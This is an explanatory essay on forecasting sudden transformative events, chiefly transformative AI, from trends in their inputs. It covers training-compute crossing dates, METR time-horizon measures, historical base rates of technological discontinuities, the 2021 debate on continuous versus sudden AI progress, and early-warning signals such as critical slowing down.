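# Forecasting a sudden transformative event from trends in its inputs

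## What it means to forecast a sudden event from its inputs

Forecasting from inputs means estimating when an event will happen by tracking its causes. Forecasters use this method when the quantity they care about stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, which leaves them little to track before the rise. The *input* is a measurable quantity that drives the event, such as the number of people infected with a virus or the money a company spends on computers. The *output* is the thing people care about, such as overfull hospitals or a technology's effect on the economy. The *threshold* is the level of the input at which the event becomes possible or occurs, and the *crossing date* is when the input is projected to reach that level.

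Much of the writing on the method concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The case for forecasting such AI from its inputs rests partly on the premise that there would be few visible signs of its approach. In 2026 that premise is only partly true. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, combines the results of many tests into one capability score. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Forecasters can now track this output as well as project the inputs.

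### Where extending a curve works

A demographer can forecast when the world's population will reach ten billion by extending the existing curve. Statisticians estimate population directly, it has grown for a long time, and ten billion is just a higher value of the same quantity. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used this example in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021) to show that forecasters of transformative AI have no comparable trend to extend, such as an index of the "weirdness of the world" that climbs a little every year. He also contrasted transformative AI with elections, which have a known date and hundreds of past polls whose accuracy forecasters can check. Transformative AI has no scheduled date and no record of similar forecasts, and it may be decades away.

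Karnofsky's answer was to look at the event's immediate causes. In January 2020 COVID-19 had caused few deaths and there was no general sense of an emergency, but the case count was growing alarmingly fast. Some people projected from that growth that hospitals would overflow and schools would close. Climatologists similarly project greenhouse gas emissions and calculate the temperature from those. Extending the temperature trend of recent decades would probably predict less warming by 2100. Astronomers can estimate when the sun will die even though the days are not getting darker.

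In all of these cases, scientists understand the link between input and output fairly well. Infected people fall ill at a rate that doctors can measure, and physicists can calculate how carbon dioxide traps heat. For AI, that link is disputed. In a companion essay, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky acknowledged that the AI method is less trustworthy than the forecasts he compared it to, because it is less simple and direct than a model of COVID-19's spread and lacks the decades of expert work behind climate models.

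Karnofsky's argument also assumes that, if society and computing keep advancing, someone will almost inevitably build AI that can automate the work of science. He reasoned that human brains are numerous and need no rare materials, so people should eventually be able to reproduce the key parts of what brains do. On that basis, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Someone who rejects the premise can still calculate a crossing date, but should read it as roughly when the event would happen if it happens at all.

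### The trouble with a curve of AI ability

Forecasters could instead plot how capable AI systems are and extend that line, but Karnofsky could think of no way to define the vertical axis that experts would not fiercely dispute. The method would work well, he wrote, if AI systems passed a fourth-grade science exam one year and a fifth-grade exam some time later, and went on at a steady pace to doctorates and Nobel-worthy research. AI has not developed in that order. A computer played superhuman chess in 1997, long before any software could reliably tell photographs of dogs from those of cats. Perhaps AI systems will match insects, then mice, then monkeys, then humans, in which case the ability to do science might appear only at the very end. Karnofsky also found that researchers disagreed about progress that had already happened. One friend would call a new result huge and another would call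 it minor.

Asking experts for dates did not solve the problem. Karnofsky thought the best attempt was the 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave a median of about 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A randomly chosen group gave a median of about 2138 for the full automation of labour, which should follow soon after. The gap of almost eighty years between answers to such similar questions suggested to Karnofsky that the researchers had not thought very hard about either.

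One ordering he mentioned and set aside was that AI systems might first do anything a human can do in one second, then anything a human can do in ten seconds, and so on. He expected this progression to be confusing to forecast from. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since built a widely shared chart on much the same idea. Its researchers time skilled humans on software tasks, then find the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon (frontier models are the most capable of the day). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

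That is a steep output trend, though what it measures is still disputed. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

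The writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He argues from data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI that the tasks it completes in real research are far shorter than one would expect from METR's chart, and that the gap widened between June and October. He blames a selection effect, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Both findings can be true if growth is fast on checkable tasks and slower on messy ones. Karnofsky's complaint about the vertical axis still applies in a narrower form, since nobody has settled which kind of work matters most for transforming an economy. Forecasting from an output trend also requires a threshold, and nobody has established how long a task an AI system must be able to complete to have a transformative effect.

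### Calculating a crossing date

Take a pot of water at 20 °C that warms by 5 °C a minute. It has 80 degrees to go, so it reaches 100 °C in 80 / 5 = 16 minutes. A cook with a thermometer can work this out after a minute or two, while a cook who watches for steam learns very little until near the end. Karnofsky used the same image in Fahrenheit: the water has gone from 70° to 150° without a bubble, and at 212° it will bubble. (Kettles do hiss before they boil, and some systems give subtler warnings, such as the sluggish recovery from small disturbances that researchers call critical slowing down.)

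The water warms by equal steps. Infections and computing power tend instead to multiply by a roughly constant factor in each period, which makes their growth exponential. If *x*₀ is the present level of the input and *g* its growth rate, the level after time *t* is *x*₀e^(*gt*). Set that equal to the threshold, take the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides, and solve for *t*:

**time to crossing = (ln threshold − ln present level) / g**

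This is the same calculation as for the pot, with logarithms in place of degrees. For an input that grows fivefold a year, *g* is ln 5, or about 1.61 per year. Using 5 instead gives a date that is much too early.

### Training compute as the input

For AI, forecasters most often track training compute. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its instructions step by step. Karnofsky describes training as a massive amount of trial and error, in which the model guesses, receives the right answer, adjusts its internal settings and tries again, millions of times. Every guess and adjustment takes arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, not the number performed per second.

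Training runs use so much compute that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI lists a small image-recognition network from 2010 at 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some twelve orders of magnitude more. Since 2020, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year, doubling every 5.2 months.

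Scaling laws are much of the reason for thinking that compute drives ability. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. For a language model, prediction error is roughly how badly it guesses the next word of a text. A simple version is error = E + aC^(−b), where C is training compute and researchers estimate E, a and b from the runs. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the error above E by the same fraction, about 11% if b = 0.05 (an illustrative value). Forecasters can use the formula to predict the error of a model that nobody has trained yet, but it does not give the error at which a model could do a scientist's job, so they have to estimate that threshold another way.

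Suppose, as an exercise, that transformative AI required a single training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the figure for Grok 4. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6, and dividing that by the continuous annual growth rate of 1.61 gives 4.7 years from the date of the Grok 4 run. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. The table also includes a much slower case.

| Growth in training compute per year | *g* | Years per order of magnitude | Years to grow 2,000-fold |
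|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| 4× | 1.39 | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| 5× | 1.61 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 6× | 1.79 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The forecast crossing date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so large errors in the threshold move the date relatively little. If the input grows fivefold each year, a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only 1.4 years. An error of a factor of a million moves it by 8.6 years, which is still tolerable for a forecast over decades. A fall in the growth rate causes a larger error the further away the threshold is.

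### What the pot of water takes for granted

The cook can rely on having the right input, a steady trend, a known threshold, and water that boils when it reaches that threshold. An AI forecaster has to establish each of these separately and can be wrong about any of them.

Forecasting a sudden event from its inputs means tracking a quantity that drives the event, as one tracks the temperature of water to predict when it will boil. For AI, training compute is a plausible quantity to track, but AI progress can speed up when compute growth does not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a recent case at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October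 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the company's use of AI in its own research. A forecaster tracking only training compute would have missed the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

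The cook's trend may not hold either. A pot on a low flame loses more heat as it gets hotter, so it warms more slowly over time. Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, and that this may stop once they hold a much larger share of the world's supply. Their growth would then depend more directly on how fast manufacturers produce chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate in the slow row of the table. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the wait in the exercise would increase from 4.7 years to 8.3.

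Anyone can look up the boiling point of water, which depends on altitude. In a town 1,600 metres above sea level, water boils at about 95 °C, and the wait falls to 15 minutes. For AI, nobody knows the threshold. The best-known attempt to estimate it, the "biological anchors" method, starts from the size of the human brain. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defended the method as a way of setting limits on the date. The threshold can also move. In that method, better hardware and software make the necessary training run cheaper while companies become able to spend more, and the crossing comes when they can spend as much as the run costs. If the threshold falls at rate *h* while the input rises at rate *g*, the gap closes at *g* + *h*, which replaces *g* in the formula.

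Finally, the event has to follow once the input reaches the required level. Very clean water in a smooth container can pass 100 °C without boiling. Similarly, compute may not be the only constraint on AI. Karnofsky noted that the biological anchors method could therefore give dates that are too early. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and, above all, some way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task, which may turn out to be prohibitively hard for original scientific research. He thought the method was more likely to give dates that are too late, since somebody may find a way to build such a system with far less compute than brute-force training would need.

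## How often progress jumps, and whether AI is likely to

A crossing date matters most if AI's effect on the economy arrives all at once. If the effect builds over a decade, economists can watch it happen, and the date is one piece of evidence among several. A forecaster therefore has to estimate early how likely a jump is, and most of the evidence for that estimate comes from the history of other technologies.

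### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts collects historical jumps in technology, which it calls *discontinuities*, to judge whether AI is likely to produce one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best machine of some kind scored 600 units five years ago, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new machine scores 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

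When progress is exponential, the size of a jump can be measured by counting doublings. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the figures for nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives doubled twice, from roughly half that of the same weight of TNT to twice that. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, using its full data, estimated the jump at about 7,000 years.

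The researchers chose technologies by following up their own hunches and other people's suggestions rather than at random. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. They found data for 38 trends. Ten events produced jumps that were both large (equal to at least a century of progress) and robust (a clear break with the earlier trend).

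| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 350 |
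| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. In an average trend the jumps came about once in a thousand years, yet they accounted for 14% of all the progress. Some famous advances did not count as jumps. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Computer chess improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

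### What the jumps had in common

Many of the jumps were in qualities that were not central to the technology's purpose. Trends in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each (counting the smaller and less certain ones), against 0.7 for all other trends. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired 25 miles into the air, but it was accurate enough only to hit a city. Perhaps engineers could have broken such records earlier but had no good reason to. This makes a jump in AI's general ability somewhat less likely, because many companies are already trying hard to raise it.

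Jumps in the record speed for crossing the Atlantic had a different cause, which a forecaster can use. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. With enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, so their growing speed did not count towards the record until one could fly some 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best liner.

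The 1957 missile is a stricter case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have forecast this jump. The input here is range, and the threshold is the width of the ocean. The output, the speed record for crossings, showed no sign of the jump beforehand.

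Nuclear weapons had a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. They also depended on newly discovered physics and a huge, sudden rise in spending. AI may well have thresholds, but spending on it has been rising publicly for years.

Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect fast progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

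### Why the base rates differ

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its 32% is at best an upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and reading about each one. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

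That figure is lower than 32% but much higher than the 5% that kept coming up in a 2021 debate about AI. An AI Impacts researcher explained in a comment on Sempere's post that the group's percentage is the share of strong candidates that turned out to have a large, robust jump, while Sempere had roughly estimated the share of technologies that are strong candidates. Both had looked at eight of the same technologies, and AI Impacts had confirmed a large, robust jump in three of the seven that Sempere rated most highly. Three sevenths of 24% is about 10%, close to the 8% he got by assuming that a third of his big jumps would survive closer study.

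Perhaps one technology in ten has a large, robust jump at some point in its history, but the chance in a given decade is much lower. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to 30%, with maybe a 2% chance each year if a jump happens at all. Over ten years that comes to 0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or 5.5%. He said he had not made the adjustment in a principled way, and that the yearly rate might hold only while humans do the research.

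His sample has its own weakness, because he relied on his judgement where AI Impacts had data. He counted Gutenberg's printing press as a big jump, but AI Impacts did not because its figures for early book prices were too uncertain. He also gave a "maybe" to the type of transistor that made integrated circuits possible. Critics replied that the amount of computing a dollar buys grew at almost the same rate before and after that transistor was invented.

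The choice of measure or trend can create or remove a jump even when the data are good. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025), the first atomic bombs were not clearly better than ordinary explosives per dollar. The ship *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and extending that curve shrinks the jump to 11 or 13 years.

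Measuring jumps in years also makes them hard to find when the trend is already steep. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, ten years of growth in the length of software tasks is 17 doublings, or about 140,000-fold. If an AI model went overnight from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working lifetime, the jump would be just under ten years by AI Impacts' method, too small to count even as moderate. One commenter on Sempere's post made the same point about money. If a secret $1 trillion project had appeared when the biggest AI projects cost about $100 million, it would have been less than four years ahead of the trend. So a finding that AI has had no discontinuity means only that it has stayed near a trend, and the trend itself may be alarming.

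The base rates also omit measures that start at zero. AI Impacts excludes these because the first scooter ever made would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in scooters. The economic effect of an AI that can replace scientists might be such a measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board) argues that if the new measure mattered, some older and broader one would jump too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right, but the question is then whether the broader measure would jump, which the history of technologies like scooters and bridges does not settle.

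### Growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, makes a separate historical argument using the broadest measure of all, world economic output. He fitted curves to estimates of output over two million years and found three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each mode, and each mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He writes that this pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

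In 2008 he offered less extreme numbers. Econlib (2008) quoted his estimate that growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that an economy that doubles in 15 years would double in a week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors actually gives three weeks to three months.)

Ege Erdil turned the pattern into a probability in Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay for a forecasting site. In Hanson's data the foraging phase lasted 8.9 doublings of output and the farming phase 7.5. The industrial phase has lasted about 10 so far. Erdil assumed that a phase has the same unknown chance of ending at every point, and started with no firm view about how large that chance is. He used a simulation, but one can get his answer from a formula:

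**chance of at least *k* more doublings = (26.4 / (26.4 + *k*))²**

The 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed, and the exponent is the number of phases that have ended. For two more doublings the formula gives 0.86, which leaves a 14% chance that the industrial phase ends before then, or within about 40 years at Erdil's 20 years per doubling. He gave AI a 65% chance of being the cause if a transition came in the next century or so. Raising the 14% to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely if the transition is near as if it is not. Erdil thought the evidence at the time was far weaker than that.

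He also estimated that people could have had less than half a doubling time of warning before the past transitions, which today would be under ten years. If he is right, steady economic growth now is little evidence against a transition in the 2040s.

The obvious objection is that two transitions do not establish a law. Farming and industry may have taken off for unrelated reasons, and the word "phase" implies a common mechanism that nobody has shown. The data are also poor. Erdil notes that the foraging phase might have been ten times shorter than Hanson's figures assume. His result depends on the shape of the curve as well. He tried a version that makes very long phases more likely, and there the chance of a transition within two doublings is only about 5%. (He preferred the first version because thousands of doublings in a row may be physically impossible.)

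It is also unclear whether there were distinct modes at all. Karnofsky wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the much faster growth of the last 200 years could be a new mode or the result of continuous acceleration. A more modest argument survives these objections. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, which calls it an ignorance perspective, argues that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons economists do not fully understand, so it would be overconfident to rule out another speed-up. That supports giving a transition some probability, but it gives no basis for estimating whether the next one would take two years or fifty.

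### The 2021 dispute over continuity

In a long series of written conversations in late 2021, three AI safety researchers argued about jumps in progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected AI to have little effect on economic growth until a system became powerful enough to end the world quickly. Paul Christiano expected AI to transform the economy at a rate people could see. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, mostly questioned Yudkowsky's view.

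Yudkowsky's central point was that smooth inputs do not guarantee smooth effects. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the last. He noted that a reactor behaves very differently at a factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would fall to about 45 at 0.999 and grow to about 22 billion at 1.001. He saw the same pattern in evolution. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the planet.

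The arithmetic is sound and shows that 95% of a technology need not bring most of its effects, but it does not show that AI has a threshold of this kind. Christiano had replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, whereas AI companies are aiming directly at useful ability. Yudkowsky objected that the example still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a very wide range of new skills. That is a fair reason not to rule out a jump, but it gives no probability.

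Christiano argued that when a technology is about to become valuable, people invest in it and sell its weaker versions, so its effects arrive earlier and build up more gradually. In his view, large jumps mostly happen in small fields that few people care about, and they become rarer as a field turns into an industry. He accepted that the atomic bomb was the most extreme case on record, but thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions of dollars to make nuclear weapons a significant improvement in destruction per dollar.

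Christiano and Yudkowsky tested this on the board game Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a top professional in 2016. Christiano first put DeepMind's later system, AlphaZero, about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After going over the numbers, he settled on about ten years, which would make it a borderline moderate discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously spent on Go programs. Yudkowsky doubted the scale of measurement and thought investors were less far-sighted than Christiano assumed, since he had read about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande weeks before they shook the markets.

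Progress since then has looked more like the industry Christiano described. Investment has been heavy, and Epoch AI's capability score has risen fairly steadily. But Yudkowsky also expected useful, unthreatening systems to come before the dangerous one, so smooth progress up to that point is only weak evidence against his view. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would not name a nearer event on which their forecasts differed.

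Ngo argued that humans will do whatever AI systems cannot yet do, so each new ability adds something to the economy when it arrives. He suggested that culture may have changed early humans so abruptly because they had no such help. Yudkowsky answered that companies would settle for easy profits from adding one AI skill to a human business, and that laws would delay anything more ambitious. Some gaps in AI's abilities are also hard for people to fill. He thought a car that drove itself perfectly in 99% of situations was almost worthless economically.

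Suppose a job consists of many tasks that are all necessary, AI does a share *s* of them at almost no cost, and the workers move to the rest. Output per worker is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). It doubles at 50% automation, rises tenfold at 90%, and rises a hundredfold at 99%. Ngo is right that the effects start long before full automation. But automating the last tenth of the tasks raises output far more than automating the first nine tenths, so output still rises sharply at the end even if the automated share grows steadily. Human help therefore makes it likely that the economy shows some effect beforehand, but it doesn't make the final rise gradual.

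If AI speeds up AI research, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and this feedback loop could make that rise steeper. AI Impacts was unconvinced, because feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate anything. It said it would take the argument more seriously given a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop. The acceleration at Anthropic, which METR attributed mostly to AI's help with research, is evidence that a loop has begun. So far the loop has made growth faster but has not produced a jump.

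### Ability, impact and attention

People who argue about whether AI will be sudden often mean different things by "sudden". They may mean a jump in *ability* (what a system can do), in *impact* (such as its effect on output, jobs or war), or in *attention* (when the public or a government suddenly notices). Each can happen without the others. The steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump in ability with little commercial impact. Penicillin got plenty of attention, but AI Impacts could find no jump associated with it.

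The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows how easily the claims get mixed up. It had 175 billion parameters, the internal settings a model adjusts in training, while Microsoft's largest model of a few months earlier had 17 billion. Sempere suggested it might be a discontinuity, partly because it had passed his own threshold for "scarily good", though how scared an observer feels is closer to a measure of attention. Other commenters replied that its prediction error was roughly in line with the scaling laws. Both could be right, because a particular skill can go from useless to usable while error falls steadily. Researchers call skills that seem to appear this way emergent abilities.

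Another commenter thought that the search for continuity missed the point, because what matters is whether a change is abrupt for the people who have to respond to it. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but most governments were still unprepared. That is a good reason to consider the speed of events as well as whether they follow a trend. The trend is still useful, since anyone who watched the curve in January 2020 had a few weeks' warning.

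Transformative AI is defined by its impact, so forecasters of it need to weigh how likely a jump in impact is. Evidence about AI's abilities bears on that only indirectly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Erdil said that AI has automated so little of the economy that extending the trend would suggest a wait of centuries, a conclusion he rejects.

### Choosing a weight

Claims about "sudden" progress need a testable definition. Under one from the 2021 debate, the arrival of transformative AI is sudden if the world economy doubles in a single year without first having doubled over a four-year period. If the four-year doubling comes first, the arrival is steep but continuous. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which would be obvious as it happened.

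Roughly 10% of all technologies seem to have had a large, robust jump in progress, which suggests a starting probability of about 10% that AI progress will be sudden. Critical thresholds and AI's role in its own research are reasons to raise that estimate, while heavy investment, the fairly smooth record of AI benchmarks and the help of human workers are reasons to keep it low. An estimate between 10% and 30% seems defensible. People persuaded by Yudkowsky will go well above that because they rely on an argument about how intelligence works rather than on a base rate.

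The weight a forecaster gives to a sudden arrival affects how much normal economic statistics should lower their forecast. Suppose their crossing date implies a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years. Suppose also that if the arrival is going to be steep but continuous, there is an 80% chance that economic statistics would already show it, and that if it is going to be sudden, or is not coming within five years, they would look normal. The statistics do look normal, so by Bayes' rule a forecaster who gives "sudden" no weight should cut the 20% to about 5%. With a weight of 10% the answer is about 7%, and with 30% it is about 10%. Someone certain that any arrival would be sudden should stay at 20%. The 80% is a guess, and a better figure would require knowing how early such events tend to show up in economic statistics.

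## When a system gives warning before it tips

Physicists and ecologists have found that some systems fluctuate differently as they approach a threshold, even while their average condition changes little. Such a change is a *precursor* if it reliably comes before the event, and the *lead time* is the time between the warning and the event. The theory behind these changes also shows when to expect no warning.

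Physicists call the quantity that drives a transition the *control parameter*, which corresponds to the input. The *order parameter* distinguishes one state from the other and corresponds roughly to the output. In a bar of iron, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation, which is how strongly the atoms' magnetic directions line up.

### Continuous and first-order transitions

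As an iron bar warms towards about 770 °C, its magnetisation falls to zero without a jump, though faster and faster near the end. Physicists call this a continuous phase transition. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, treats the Ising model as the emblematic simple model of such transitions. The model is a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. Close to the critical temperature, large patches of arrows line up and take a long time to change, so the magnetisation fluctuates widely and slowly.

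Freezing is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. Density, for example, falls by about 8% when water turns to ice. Liquid water at 1 °C is still stable, and its fluctuations give almost no sign that freezing is near.

Some lakes and ocean currents can settle into either of two stable states. In a clear shallow lake, plants hold down the sediment, and the clear water lets more plants grow. If too much fertiliser washes in, the plants die and the lake turns murky, which stops them from growing back. Ecologists call such a sudden switch tipping.

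### Critical slowing down

Let *x* be a system's distance from its normal state. The system returns to normal at a rate λ while random shocks keep disturbing it:

**dx = −λx dt + σ dW**

Here dt is a short time interval, σ is the size of the shocks, and dW is a random number with mean zero and variance dt. Without shocks, any deviation would decay as e^(−λt), so λ is the recovery rate.

The variance and autocorrelation of *x* both depend on λ, and both can be measured. In each short interval dt, the pull towards normal reduces the variance *V* by 2λ*V* dt, and the shocks add σ² dt. These balance when *V* = σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation is the correlation between each value of *x* and the value one time unit earlier. It equals e^(−λ), the average fraction of a deviation that remains after one time unit.

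If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation goes from 0.37 to 0.90. The effects of the shocks last longer and accumulate, even though the shocks are no bigger. This *critical slowing down* happens because λ falls to zero at a tipping point of this kind, where the forces that restore the normal state stop outweighing the forces that push the system away from it.

Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, illustrates it with a standard model of a harvested population:

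**dX/dt = X(1 − X/10) − cX²/(X² + 1)**

The first term is natural growth, the second is the catch, and *c* is the harvest pressure. Solving the equation for the well-stocked state gives the values below, assuming the random shocks are small and stay the same size.

| Harvest pressure *c* | Population | Recovery rate λ | Variance (first row = 1) | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.78 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
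| 2.0 | 7.3 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 4.1 | 0.82 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.96 |

At a harvest pressure of about 2.604, the well-stocked state disappears and the population crashes to about 0.44. The manager of this fishery would have seen the stock decline beforehand, but would have seen no sign in that decline that raising the harvest by another 0.2% would remove 90% of the remaining fish. The variance is a better guide, but it rises by only about 65% over the first 60% of the way to the threshold, and most of the increase comes when there is little time left to act.

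Cutting the harvest back to 2.6 would not restore the fish stock. The depleted stock recovers only if harvest pressure falls below about 1.79. Between 1.79 and 2.604, both the full and the depleted stock are stable.

### Warnings in real systems

Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for such warnings in *Nature* in 2009. Autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate shifts in the distant past, including the one about 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. Variance in recordings of brain activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. Some systems also flicker, switching briefly into the other state and back before they switch for good. There is evidence that the climate did this before the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold period that began about 12,800 years ago.

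The reviewers thought that such signals could help people judge whether a transition was becoming more likely, but that its timing would remain hard to predict. They also noted a problem specific to financial markets, where traders who find a pattern that predicts prices profit from it until it disappears.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a stronger test on a whole lake. Ecologists gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web finished changing. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, so anyone hoping to prevent the shift would have had less time than that. The comparison lake makes this better evidence than a historical record, although it is a single experiment.

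A long lead time may also require a very long record. Boulton, Allison and Lenton simulated the collapse of a major system of ocean currents in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (2014). They found warning signals up to 250 years before the collapse, but detecting them took about 550 years of monitoring. Scientists have measured the real currents continuously only since 2004.

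### Collapses without warning

A large enough shock can tip a system that is far from its threshold. In the fishery model at a harvest pressure of 2, a stock of 7.3 is stable, but if a disease cut it below 2, it would settle at about 0.7. The recovery rate does not fall beforehand, so a monitoring programme would have nothing to detect. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen argued in 2010 that random fluctuations, rather than a slow approach to a threshold, set off abrupt climate shifts recorded in ice cores.

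Warning signs can also come late when the input changes quickly. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated 10,000 runs of a simple system while moving its control parameter steadily through the threshold. The system lagged behind the parameter, and the clearest rise in variance and autocorrelation came long after the system had crossed the threshold, just before it tipped. The signal was weaker when estimated from single records, which are all that an observer of the real climate has. Because of the delay, however, a system that has crossed its threshold but not yet tipped may recover if the input falls again in time.

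A system can also tip without its input reaching the threshold, if the input changes too quickly. A waiter can move a tray of glasses slowly across a room, but will knock them over by jerking the tray the same distance. How fast is too fast depends on how quickly the system recovers. Training compute may be growing too fast for this kind of warning, but it is unclear what recovery time to compare its growth with.

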